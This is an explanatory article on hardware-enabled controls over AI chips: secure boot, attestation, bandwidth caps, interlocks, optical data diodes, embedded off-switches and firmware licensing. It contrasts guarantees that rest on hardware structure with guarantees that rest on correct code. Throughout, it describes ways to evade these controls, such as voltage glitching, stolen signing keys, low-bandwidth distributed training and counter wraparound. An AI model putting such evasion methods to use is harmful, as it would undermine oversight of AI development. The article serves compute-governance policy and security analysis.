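# Design guarantees and correctness guarantees in on-chip controls on AI compute

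## What is the difference between a design guarantee and a correctness guarantee?

On-chip controls are features of an AI chip, or of hardware sealed in with it, that limit, record or prove what its operators do with it. A control provides a design guarantee if it relies on the hardware being unable to do something, and a correctness guarantee if it relies on code working properly. These are working definitions, because the literature on AI hardware has no settled names for the two. For example, a control might limit how fast chips exchange data, which matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. A manufacturer could build a chip with no fast link to other chips. This is a design guarantee, because no program can speed up a chip that lacks the link. Another manufacturer could build the fast link and ship the chip with firmware (low-level code that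 runs on a chip's own small processors) that keeps the link switched off. This chip performs the same in ordinary use, but it has only a correctness guarantee, because it stays slow only as long as the firmware works properly and nobody replaces it.

Proposals for on-chip controls cover more than data links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes location checks, which show where a chip is, and licences, which a chip would need in order to compute. A usage counter tallies the arithmetic a chip performs, and a bandwidth cap limits how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The most ambitious proposal, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would seal an AI chip in an enclosure with a small auditable processor that checks the chip's work against agreed rules.

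Governments want these controls partly to enforce export restrictions. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, and *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes large-scale smuggling that undermines those limits. In November 2026, three chip-security bills were under consideration for the US Senate's defence authorisation act, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

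Rules about training AI models create a different need, for a way to check how much computation developers used. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all of them relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The problem is harder between rival states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that major powers will hesitate to restrict their own AI development without credible assurance that competitors are doing the same, and that there is no inspector they would all trust.

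### The layers of an AI chip

Whether a control gives one kind of guarantee or the other depends largely on the layer that enforces it.

| Layer | What it contains | What can change it after manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Physical structure | Transistors, wiring, connections to memory and other chips | Physical rework |
| Fixed logic | Circuits with a set function, such as checking a signature | Physical rework |
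| Code in read-only memory | The first instructions a security processor runs at power-on | Physical rework |
| Firmware | Programs for the chip's own small processors | An update, usually one with the maker's signature |
| Driver and host software | Programs on the server's ordinary processor | Anyone who controls the server |

A chain of checks at start-up prevents the operator from running modified firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the chain on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips begins in a small security processor, which starts as soon as the chip has power and runs code from read-only memory. The driver sends this processor the address of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts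 that firmware, which then checks and launches the larger program that manages the chip.

This procedure is secure boot, a start-up check that lets a chip run only firmware signed by an authorised party. All the later checks rely on a key and minimal logic called the chip's root of trust. The logic can be circuitry or code in read-only memory. On some of Nvidia's control processors, the hardware verifies the signature on the most privileged code, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. Some devices add rollback protection, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes as a rule that the firmware's version number must exceed a value in secure memory. Without it, an operator could load an old release that the maker signed before anyone discovered its vulnerability.

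A signature shows who approved a program but is no evidence that the program is correct. Secure boot will load faulty firmware, or firmware with a hidden function, if the maker has signed it.

An outsider also can't learn anything from secure boot, because the checking happens inside the chip. With remote attestation, the chip produces a signed report of which code it has loaded, typically as a set of hashes, and the outsider compares them with the hashes of the code they expect. The outsider can trust the report only if the key used to sign it has stayed secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) pieces together how this works on Nvidia's H100 from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted communications. Each chip has a unique identity key, which Nvidia burns into fuses during manufacture, and only one of the chip's small processors can read it. Most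 of the code involved is closed-source, so an outsider with a valid report may know exactly which program the chip has loaded but be unable to find out what that program does.

### The two definitions

Let H be a chip as built, s any program that someone might run on it, and P a property, for instance "the chip exchanges at most 400 gigabytes of data per second with other chips". A design guarantee is the claim that P holds on H for every program:

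P(H, s) for all s.

"Every" includes firmware that the maker signed by mistake, firmware signed with a stolen key, and programs that nobody has written yet, so a single program that breaks P refutes the claim. The argument for such a claim rests on what the hardware lacks, so a person can make it without reading any code.

A correctness guarantee is the claim that P holds on H for one particular program, s₀. Three further facts have to be true before the claim reveals anything about a chip in use:

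1. s₀ meets its specification, and the specification captures P.
2. s₀ is the program actually running.
3. H executes s₀ faithfully.

Each of these can fail without the others. Petrie and Aarne list ways to attack a flexHEG device, and most of them fit this breakdown. A buffer overflow (feeding a program more data than it has room for, so that the excess corrupts its memory) exploits a program that does not meet its specification. If an attacker disguises a forbidden workload so that the checking program classes it as permitted, the program may be following its specification exactly, and the flaw is in the specification. Stolen authorisation keys can undermine any assurance about which program is running. Physically resetting a usage counter, or planting a backdoor in the circuit during manufacture, breaks the link between the program and what the hardware does.

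Some attacks involve two of the three. In the most common physical attack on secure boot, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. The hardware fails to execute the check faithfully, so the wrong program runs.

The formula for a design guarantee covers every program, but only on the chip H, so the guarantee no longer applies if someone opens the package and adds a wire. The chip must also match the design that the argument describes. A correctness guarantee depends on the integrity of both the hardware and the code. In security engineering, a claim's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold, and it is nearly always larger for a correctness guarantee than for a design guarantee.

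A control built into silicon does not necessarily give a design guarantee. The H100 already contains hardware counters that track floating-point operations, and in principle a regulator could use them to measure training. But Ansari rates this as the weakest of the metering designs against a determined opponent, because firmware interfaces give access to the counters, which Nvidia built for debugging. Whether a regulator receives a true count therefore depends on code, even though the counting happens in hardware.

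Export law has already included a limit on data links. In October 2022 the US government restricted chips that exceeded a threshold of processing performance and that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more (Federal Register, 2022). The phrase "programmable to have" is in effect an early legal version of the distinction, because a chip with a fast link would still count as fast even if its firmware slowed the link down. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip for Chinese customers. Lee (2022), in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported for Reuters that the A800's transfer rate was 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600, and that according to Nvidia the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit.

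That wording describes a design guarantee, and the only public support for it was the manufacturer's word. The rule required nothing more, because it defined a chip's transfer rate as the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. A chip's transfer rate can be low because connections are missing, because the factory permanently disabled them, or because of a setting, and the published figure does not show which of these is the reason. For the later Hopper and Blackwell chips, the Linux kernel documentation lists the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip link, among the settings that its interface can read or change without a firmware update. This does not show that anyone could have unlocked an A800.

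The A800 also shows that a property P can hold on every chip, against every program, and still not achieve the policy's purpose. In October 2023 the US government tightened its rules to close what Fortune (2023) called a loophole, and the new restrictions covered both the A800 and the H800, the equivalent version of the H100. Nobody had to break the cap to prompt this change. Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s over 56 days, although those chips had about half the NVLink bandwidth of the H100.

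### Fixed logic

Fixed logic is an intermediate case between the missing link and the blocked link. It is circuitry whose function the maker sets at manufacture and no update can change. Like firmware, it can make decisions and contain mistakes.

One design that Ansari reviews, by the flexHEG researcher James Petrie, would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block would hold a public key in read-only memory, use a dedicated circuit to check the signature on a licence, and keep a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. Without a valid licence, the block would cut off logic that the chip needs to function. Each block would take fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add less than 1 per cent to the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

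The behaviour of these blocks is wired in, so they run no program and no firmware update could change them. They may still fail to meet their specification. If the signature circuit has a flaw that makes it accept certain forged licences, for example, then some input defeats the control, and the claim "for all s" has been false since the chip was made.

Fixed logic can give a design guarantee in the full sense, provided that the circuit is correct. An inspector can confirm that a connection is absent by looking for it, but to confirm that a signature checker rejects every forgery, someone has to reason about everything the circuit might do, much as they would for code. The same applies to code in read-only memory.

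Mistakes in fixed logic are also permanent. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement against proposals for remote disabling of its chips, calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The same worry applies to any fixed circuit with an error in it. But it isn't a decisive objection by itself, since Nvidia's own chips start from code in read-only memory that the company cannot patch. Putting a function beyond the reach of an attacker's update makes its errors permanent too, and this is less of a drawback for small, simple logic that people can examine thoroughly before manufacture.

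### Provers, verifiers and adversaries

How much the difference matters depends on who makes a claim to whom. The prover operates the chips and makes claims about them, such as that no training run exceeded a threshold. The verifier, who may be a regulator or a rival state, wants evidence for those claims.

Petrie and Aarne sort untrustworthy provers into two types. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. They count AI companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries, and expect any cheating by these companies to involve only a few trusted employees because of the risk of whistleblowers. Their example of such deception on a larger scale is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part. A state that has signed a treaty and wants to appear compliant is also a covert adversary, but has hundreds of specialists available. An overt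 adversary breaks the rules openly. For example, a state that abandons a treaty could set thousands of experts to work on the chips it already holds.

Evidence may be enough against a covert adversary. Remote attestation can show that a chip loaded approved code, and a missing or mismatched report gives the verifier a reason to investigate. But an overt adversary doesn't care about the report. Petrie and Aarne note that server software relying on attestation can verify how someone used the hardware, but can't stop them from running different software with no checks in it. Stopping an overt adversary requires a control that still works when the chip's operator openly tries to defeat it.

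The two kinds of guarantee also differ in how hard they are to defeat at scale. A state that finds a flaw in the checking code may be able to exploit it across its whole stock of chips. To get around a limit in the physical structure, it has to alter each chip, and the expense depends on the time, equipment and success rate of each modification. This is a real obstacle to a goal that needs thousands of chips, but a much weaker one when a single compromised device is enough, as it may be for someone who wants to steal a model.

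While a regulator fears evasion, a chip's owner fears that the control will spy on its work or shut it down. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns that hardware monitoring meant for the largest AI developers could also be used to surveil people who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes. O'Gara and colleagues add the risk of leaked trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne consider the international case, in which a state that took part in the design might sabotage a rival by planting a backdoor that either disables the rival's chips on a signal or introduces small, unpredictable errors into their work, much as the Stuxnet malware did to its targets.

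When the chip's owner is the verifier, the claims come from the chip's maker or the government behind the control. NVIDIA states flatly that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. A suspicious owner would like a stronger assurance, a design guarantee that no program or outside message can disable the chip.

Parts of a control can be built to offer something like a design guarantee. In the flexHEG proposal, the mechanism that reacts to tampering wipes the device's secret keys and can be set to destroy the chip, so owners have more reason to fear it than any other component. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep it self-contained and separate from the processor that checks the workload, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An owner could check this by looking for a connection between the two, regardless of what code the processor runs. A licence can't be separated from the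 chip's operation in this way, because its purpose is to stop the chip when permission runs out.

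## Which properties can a chip's hardware secure whatever software runs?

Hardware can limit how much data a chip exchanges, which devices it exchanges data with, and whether it computes at all without permission. Wires and glass alone can limit data exchange, but enforcing the permission requirement takes fixed logic that makes correct decisions.

### Caps on bandwidth

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests restricting the links between chips as a narrower alternative to denying access to chips, because a chip that cannot join a large cluster is still useful for smaller jobs. In the same year, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, described a version of this idea called the "fixed set". The chips in a set would have fast links to each other and only a very slow link to anything outside, so a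 buyer with many sets would struggle to combine them.

A slow link hampers training because the chips have to exchange so much data. In data parallelism, a common way to spread training over many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. The groups then exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's parameters. Every parameter has its own gradient, so a model with hundreds of billions of parameters produces hundreds of gigabytes of traffic per exchange. A group of chips that only answers users' questions sends and receives little more than text.

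Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put numbers on this difference, using Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. They took groups, or pods, of 128 chips and assumed that each gradient occupies two bytes and that a pod exchanges gradients after every batch of data, which means every 6.2 seconds:

405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

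For text, they used Meta's figure of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per second on 16 chips, which scales to 40,000 tokens per second for a pod. Each token takes at most 17 bits:

40,000 × 17 bits = 680,000 bits, or 85 kilobytes, per second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as answering questions.

Developers can shrink the training traffic, though. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each pod trains alone for many steps between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart report that DiLoCo matched ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges, but on a model with only 150 million parameters. They add that a later test with 1.1 billion parameters gave somewhat worse results. Other researchers compressed gradients 117-fold without harming a model's fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart assume, as a rough estimate, that a cheater could combine two separate 100-fold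 savings, and they suggest a cap that would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

| Traffic across the boundary of a 128-chip pod | Rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Training with a 10,000-fold saving | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Suggested cap (1 megabit per second) | 125 kilobytes per second |
| Text for answering questions | 85 kilobytes per second |

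Under this cap, exchanging the compressed gradients would take 18 hours, compared with about ten minutes of computing between exchanges.

The design guarantee covers only the link. If at most C bytes per second can cross the boundary, moving N bytes takes at least N/C seconds, whatever program the chips run. The hardware fixes C, but N depends on the software, and researchers keep finding ways to reduce N. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect fixed sets to bring only modest, short-lived benefits, because DeepMind's research has already cut the bandwidth needed for training by a factor of about 100.

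This objection is serious for a loose cap such as the A800's 400 gigabytes per second, but weaker for a cap of 1 megabit per second, which already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction in training traffic. A further hundredfold reduction would bring training down to 131 kilobytes per second, just above the cap. Regulators could then tighten the cap somewhat, since text can be compressed too. Scher and Thiergart think a token could probably take less than one bit, and at one bit per token a pod would need only 5 kilobytes per second.

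Newer training methods also tolerate bad connections better. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which groups of chips train without waiting for each other, so a group that falls behind or drops out does not stall the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, 16 independent groups spent 86 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 per cent for a single cluster. DeepMind's aim was reliability, but the same tolerance would help someone train covertly over slow links between scattered sites.

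A developer could also abandon data parallelism and split the model's layers between pods. The pods would have to pass intermediate results to each other for every token. For Llama, this means sending 16,384 numbers per token instead of one 17-bit code, or about 15,000 times as much data before compression. The cap would still limit the developer, but the calculation above does not show by how much.

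A bandwidth cap is useful only if it covers every route across the boundary. A hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone, at about 500 megabits per second, could let a pod join a distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

The proposal would impose the cap with network equipment instead of building it into chips. At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama onto a pod would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have a physical switch that allows full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras would check the switch's position. A cheater could also exchange gradients during the full-speed periods, but only after about 28,000 batches of isolated training, far more than the 500 steps in the DiLoCo test. The equipment would work with existing chips, but a state that left the treaty could easily remove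 it. A limit built in at the factory would be harder to undo, but it would have to leave the link fast enough to load models.

O'Gara and colleagues describe another variant, in which an authority could raise or lower a chip's cap depending on what its owner is allowed to do. Only the highest speed would be a design guarantee, as with a fast link that firmware slows down.

Exporters could also get better terms for chips with caps like these. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that firms in less trusted countries could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year if the chips had certified security features, such as fixed sets or bandwidth bottlenecks, but only 200 otherwise. The draft rule would accept features that are hard to circumvent, for example because the time or money needed to remove them rises in proportion to the number of chips. Limits in a chip's physical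 structure fit this standard well. The proposal still excludes China and Russia, because a motivated state might get around any of the features.

Some researchers would cap resources inside the chip instead. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated circuits that restrict the fast on-chip memory of an Nvidia A100. Cutting the main cache to an eighth of its size slowed the processing of prompts by up to 80 per cent but barely affected the generation of answers. Multiplying the cache's response time by eight slowed generation by 80 per cent and left prompt processing almost unchanged. The circuits would take fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements and have no software interface, so no program could turn them off. The hardware guarantees the size of the cache, but how much this slows an AI system depends on what the system is doing.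 Ma and Forzani leave the decision about when to activate the throttle to other mechanisms.

### Connections and one-way links

A cap on the quantity of data does not restrict where the permitted data goes. To control that, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component through which all data entering or leaving an AI chip must pass. If the interlock is the only data path, no program on the chip can bypass it. FlexHEG developers can rely on this without knowing the chip's internals, so the chip's maker can keep the design secret. An attacker may find it easier to feed false readings to a monitor beside the main data path than to an interlock.

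The interlock could be a block on the AI chip, a small chip next to it, part of its memory or a separate network device. An interlock closer to the processor covers more of the traffic but has to keep up with higher data rates. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over its connection to the wider network. Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed how much routing everything through such a component would reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne do estimate the computing power needed for one part of this, the encryption. It would equal about 11 per cent of an H100's for all the memory traffic, 3 per cent for NVLink and 0.5 per cent for the network connection.

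The network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, may be a promising place for an interlock because companies can replace it on existing hardware. However, chips inside the same server can exchange data over NVLink without going through this controller, so the interlock's guarantee applies to the server as a whole and not to each chip.

An interlock could also use encryption to create something like a fixed set without special wiring. The guarantee processor would give decryption keys only to approved chips, so any other chip on the network would receive unreadable data. Regulators could change this set later, unlike one built at the factory, but they would have to trust the code that hands out the keys. The hardware fixes the interlock's position, but the interlock's usefulness depends on what the guarantee processor does with the data.

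Optical parts can control connections without any logic. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes a system for rival states that uses passive splitters and data diodes. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together so that light from one continues into two. It copies the signal on a cable to a second party, and no program on the sending machine can keep any part of the signal out of the copy. An inspector can check the splitter with a microscope.

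A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. One type uses an optical isolator, which blocks light travelling backwards. Cankaya would strengthen this design by giving the sending end a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end a receiver but no laser. Software could not then make the receiving end emit light, because it would have no laser. But a diode does not stop secrets from leaving in the permitted direction.

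Cankaya's system deals with that problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. The verifier would place network taps in the prover's data centre. These are fixed-function devices that hash the traffic and send out only the hashes. A splitter would give the prover a copy of each tap's output, so the prover could recompute the hashes and check that the tap isn't leaking anything else. A dishonest tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its signals, so the prover's own equipment would receive the signal and retransmit it on a new schedule. Another splitter would let the verifier confirm that the content is unchanged. The system requires both sides to trust the optical parts, but not each other's chips.

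These parts fit on data-centre cables, so they suit AI chips already in use. For the same reason, the guarantee lasts only while the cables stay as the inspectors left them. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the cabling and of everyone who enters the building.

### The embedded off-switch

A licence has to distinguish a chip with permission from one without, and no missing wire can do this. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out in detail the design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip. It is an alternative to licensing through firmware, which would be quicker to deploy but easier to defeat with a physical attack on a single point. Each block works on its own:

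1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number as a challenge, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for this number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring and, if the licence is valid, raises the allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops the piece of essential logic that it controls.

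The chip therefore stops by default. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location.

The essential logic can be very simple. In Petrie's example, the block contains a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of the data's address. If the switch stops, data no longer reaches the right place and the computation fails.

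The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. Petrie cites a compact version with fewer than 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is nearly all of the block's 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would add about 0.5 per cent to an H100's transistor count.

The random challenge stops an owner from reusing an old licence. To estimate the chance that a challenge repeats, Petrie multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years of use. This gives 3.65 × 10¹² licences, not the 36 × 10¹² in the paper's footnote, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new challenge matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁶, not 1 in 10²⁵ as in the paper.

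The error does not affect Petrie's conclusion. Suppose an attacker held all of those licences and made all billion blocks generate a million new challenges per second for five years. The chance of even one match would be about 1 in 600, and that match would add only one allowance to one block.

### Structure and correctness in the off-switch

The design is secure partly because the chip holds only the public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. An attacker who photographs the circuit or records its power consumption finds no secret that would help to forge a licence. The authoriser keeps the matching private key elsewhere. Anyone who steals it can license every chip that accepts its signatures, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign.

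The number of blocks is another structural defence, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control. If this took 5,000 physical edits, for example, and each had a 99 per cent chance of leaving the chip intact, the chance that the chip would survive them all would be less than 1 in 10²¹. Petrie adds that the most common tools for such edits lack the resolution for the smallest features of modern AI chips.

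But the calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat the blocks one at a time. If the 10,000 blocks share a logical flaw, one attack may defeat all of them without any physical change to the chip. Adding more copies of the same circuit would not prevent this, so Petrie would mix independently designed blocks on each chip and use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification.

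Three parts of a block have to be correct. The signature check must reject every forgery. The usage counter must rise only after a valid licence and must stop at zero. A badly designed counter can wrap round from zero to its maximum value, which would give the chip a huge allowance just when the block should stop it. The random number generator must produce challenges that an attacker can neither predict nor repeat. If an attacker could disturb the generator until it produced only a few thousand different values, they could collect a licence for each value and reuse those licences indefinitely.

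Petrie sketches other blocks that avoid some of these dependencies, but each has its own weakness. One replaces the random number generator with the block's identity number combined with a counter stored in antifuses, which are bits that the block can write only once. Daily licences for five years would use about 2,000 antifuses. But writing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.

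A second alternative uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and a licence must reveal the 50 that the block selects. After 100 monthly or replacement licences, an attacker might know half of the secret and have to guess the other 25 bits of a new licence. That takes up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second. This block would remain secure after a breakthrough against public-key signatures, such as one using quantum computers, but the chip again has to store a secret. If a chip combines several types of block, an attacker has to defeat every type.

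The placement of the blocks also matters, because an attacker can rewrite a program to use only those parts of the chip that can compute without passing through a block. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to confirm that every route passes through several blocks. This is a claim about connections, like the claim that an interlock is the only data path, and checking it requires no reasoning about signatures.

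The owner also takes on risks. A faulty block could stop legitimate work, and the challenges have to leave the data centre. Petrie puts them at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that sending them out may worry the owners of isolated data centres. Their concern is reasonable because the challenges are random numbers, which look the same as encrypted data, so an owner who sees only the numbers cannot rule out a hidden message.

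### What a computation means

A security block's allowance is a count of operations, and the same operations can serve very different purposes. Petrie and Aarne point out that each chip in a distributed training run may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications, so understanding the whole workload requires information about how data moves between chips. A bandwidth cap works without this understanding only because large training runs happen to need far more traffic between chips than answering questions does. Such a cap may be enough to enforce a ban on large training runs.

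Other rules depend on content. Cankaya considers agreements under which states could run only approved AI models and could not use them for purposes such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya expects totals such as training computation to provide too little information to check compliance, and thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose. A model uses the same parameters and circuits to draft a fraudulent advertisement as an honest one, and may perform the same number of operations, so no limit on quantities, connections or directions can separate the two.

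Cankaya's taps process only the basic structure of network packets and hash the rest, because a cheater could study a fixed circuit built to recognise particular forbidden patterns and change the workload to evade it. Separate programmable machines later examine random samples of the underlying data. Investigators can update the software on these machines and re-examine old records, so a cheater has to anticipate future tests as well as present ones. However, this enlarges the trusted computing base, because any verdict about what a workload meant depends on the code that produced it.

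## Which properties depend on software being correct?

Rules about the content of a computation depend on software, because a chip's circuits do the same arithmetic whatever the numbers represent. For example, a rule might restrict training but allow inference (running a finished model to answer questions). *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides each step of training into three phases. The forward pass runs data through the model, the backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters, and the optimiser update makes the adjustments. Inference has only the forward pass. Both passes consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a circuit that multiplies matrices cannot distinguish them, but a program can do so by tracking the order of the operations and what happens to the results.

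A rule about which model a chip may run raises a similar problem. A fixed circuit could hash a model's parameters as they enter the chip, but linking those parameters to a particular answer requires tracing what the chip did with them.

Even the amount of computation is partly a matter of interpretation. The EU's guidelines count all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, including generating synthetic data (training material that a model writes), according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The operations that produce a page of text therefore count if a developer trains a model on the page but not if a customer reads it, although a counter on the chip would show the same number in both cases.

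A counter's total can also differ from an honest declaration. Chips often repeat operations during training, because recalculating a result takes less memory than storing it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer who declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish "model FLOP", which leaves out such repeats, from "hardware FLOP", which includes them. To convert one into the other, a verifier has to know which operations were repeats.

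### Rules that change over time

Regulators expect to revise these rules. In *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick expects the EU's guidelines to evolve with the technology. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers already want to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations.

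Hardware changes much more slowly than software. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a new hardware feature would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work on the feature. If training runs kept doubling in size every six months, they would grow about 170-fold in 3.7 years.

Raising a threshold doesn't necessarily require new code, because a signed licence can deliver the new number to an existing circuit. But new code is necessary if regulators change what the rule measures. For example, they may decide to count the reasoning tokens that a model generates while working towards an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares controls on inference with Ansari's list of hardware mechanisms, and finds no hardware equivalent for counting these tokens.

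If code can be updated, a future update could add surveillance or a kill switch. FlexHEG was originally meant to include permanent restrictions on what later updates could do. Petrie and colleagues think such restrictions are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Developers would have to invent a formal language for rules, general enough for future needs but simple enough that people can work out what counts as a backdoor. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update, and they would have to get it right the first time.

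### Licensing through firmware

Some software-based controls avoid interpreting the workload at all. A year before the embedded off-switch, which puts licence checks into fixed logic, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed doing the same job with a firmware update. Each licence would be a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity number of one chip, a licence number and the regulator's signature. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week of use at 1.7 billion cycles per second. After secure boot, the firmware would:

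1. Look in the chip's memory for a licence that names this chip, has a higher number than any licence used before, grants a reasonable allowance and carries a valid signature.
2. Refuse to compute if there is no such licence.
3. Otherwise, record the licence's number so that nobody can reuse it, and add the allowance to a meter.
4. Lower the meter as clock cycles pass, and return to step 1 when it reaches zero.

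Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been in use, and because every AI chip can count them. The firmware would not have to distinguish between workloads, so Petrie expected it to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Within a year, manufacturers might then have been able to update chips they had already sold.

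Even this short procedure can fail in several ways. The firmware has to compare the meter with the allowance often enough that no workload can evade the limit between checks, and its stop command has to stop the chip. It also needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite, or the owner could restore an earlier state in which the chip has no record of using the licence. Petrie suggests recording used licences in write-once fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare, so each licence would have to last longer.

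A more basic weakness is that the regulator's public key would be in the firmware file, which only the chip maker's signature protects. Anyone with the maker's signing key could release firmware that accepts a different regulator's licences or needs no licence. The off-switch avoids this by wiring the key into the chip. Two years after Petrie's proposal, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development.

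### The guarantee processor

FlexHEG was designed for more complicated rules. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a certified firmware layer that would check compliance on the chip. In the 2025 version, a separate guarantee processor does the checking. Petrie and Aarne also consider using existing processors, such as the 10 to 40 small cores reportedly in each Nvidia GPU.

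The guarantee processor would see the data and instructions that pass through the interlock. It might also read the AI chip's memory directly, along with its performance counters and power use. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several independent sources, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them. The processor would need a reliable clock, a random number generator and enough computing power to recheck some of the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest about as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

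After checking a workload, the guarantee processor would sign a certificate stating that the workload met the agreed rule. The certificate need not reveal anything else, and the device's owner could choose whether to show it. Petrie and colleagues describe how processors could build such claims from "receipts". For example, if three devices each sign a receipt for their contribution to a model, another processor can add up the contributions and certify that the total was below a threshold, without disclosing the total.

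A developer could also use receipts to show that it had not conducted a forbidden training run. It would produce receipts for permitted work that add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

Some claims cannot be checked with a calculation like this. Petrie and colleagues point out that malicious intent is not observable on a chip, and that developers may be unable to define a "safe" model precisely enough for an automatic check. In these cases, the verifier's representative could examine the detailed receipts in a controlled room, under the developer's supervision.

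### Four ways to check a workload

Petrie and Aarne describe four methods that a guarantee processor could use: logs for human auditors, automated scanning, declared compute graphs and restricted frameworks.

Logs need the least code on the device. The processor would take snapshots of the AI chip's memory at random times and store their hashes securely. At an audit, the developer would hand over full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how the chip got from one snapshot to the next. The device only has to choose unpredictable moments and calculate the hashes correctly. Auditors do the remaining checks, but they see sensitive information and may need a lot of time to rule out a disguised violation. Developers could reduce the exposure by keeping the logs sealed unless there is an incident.

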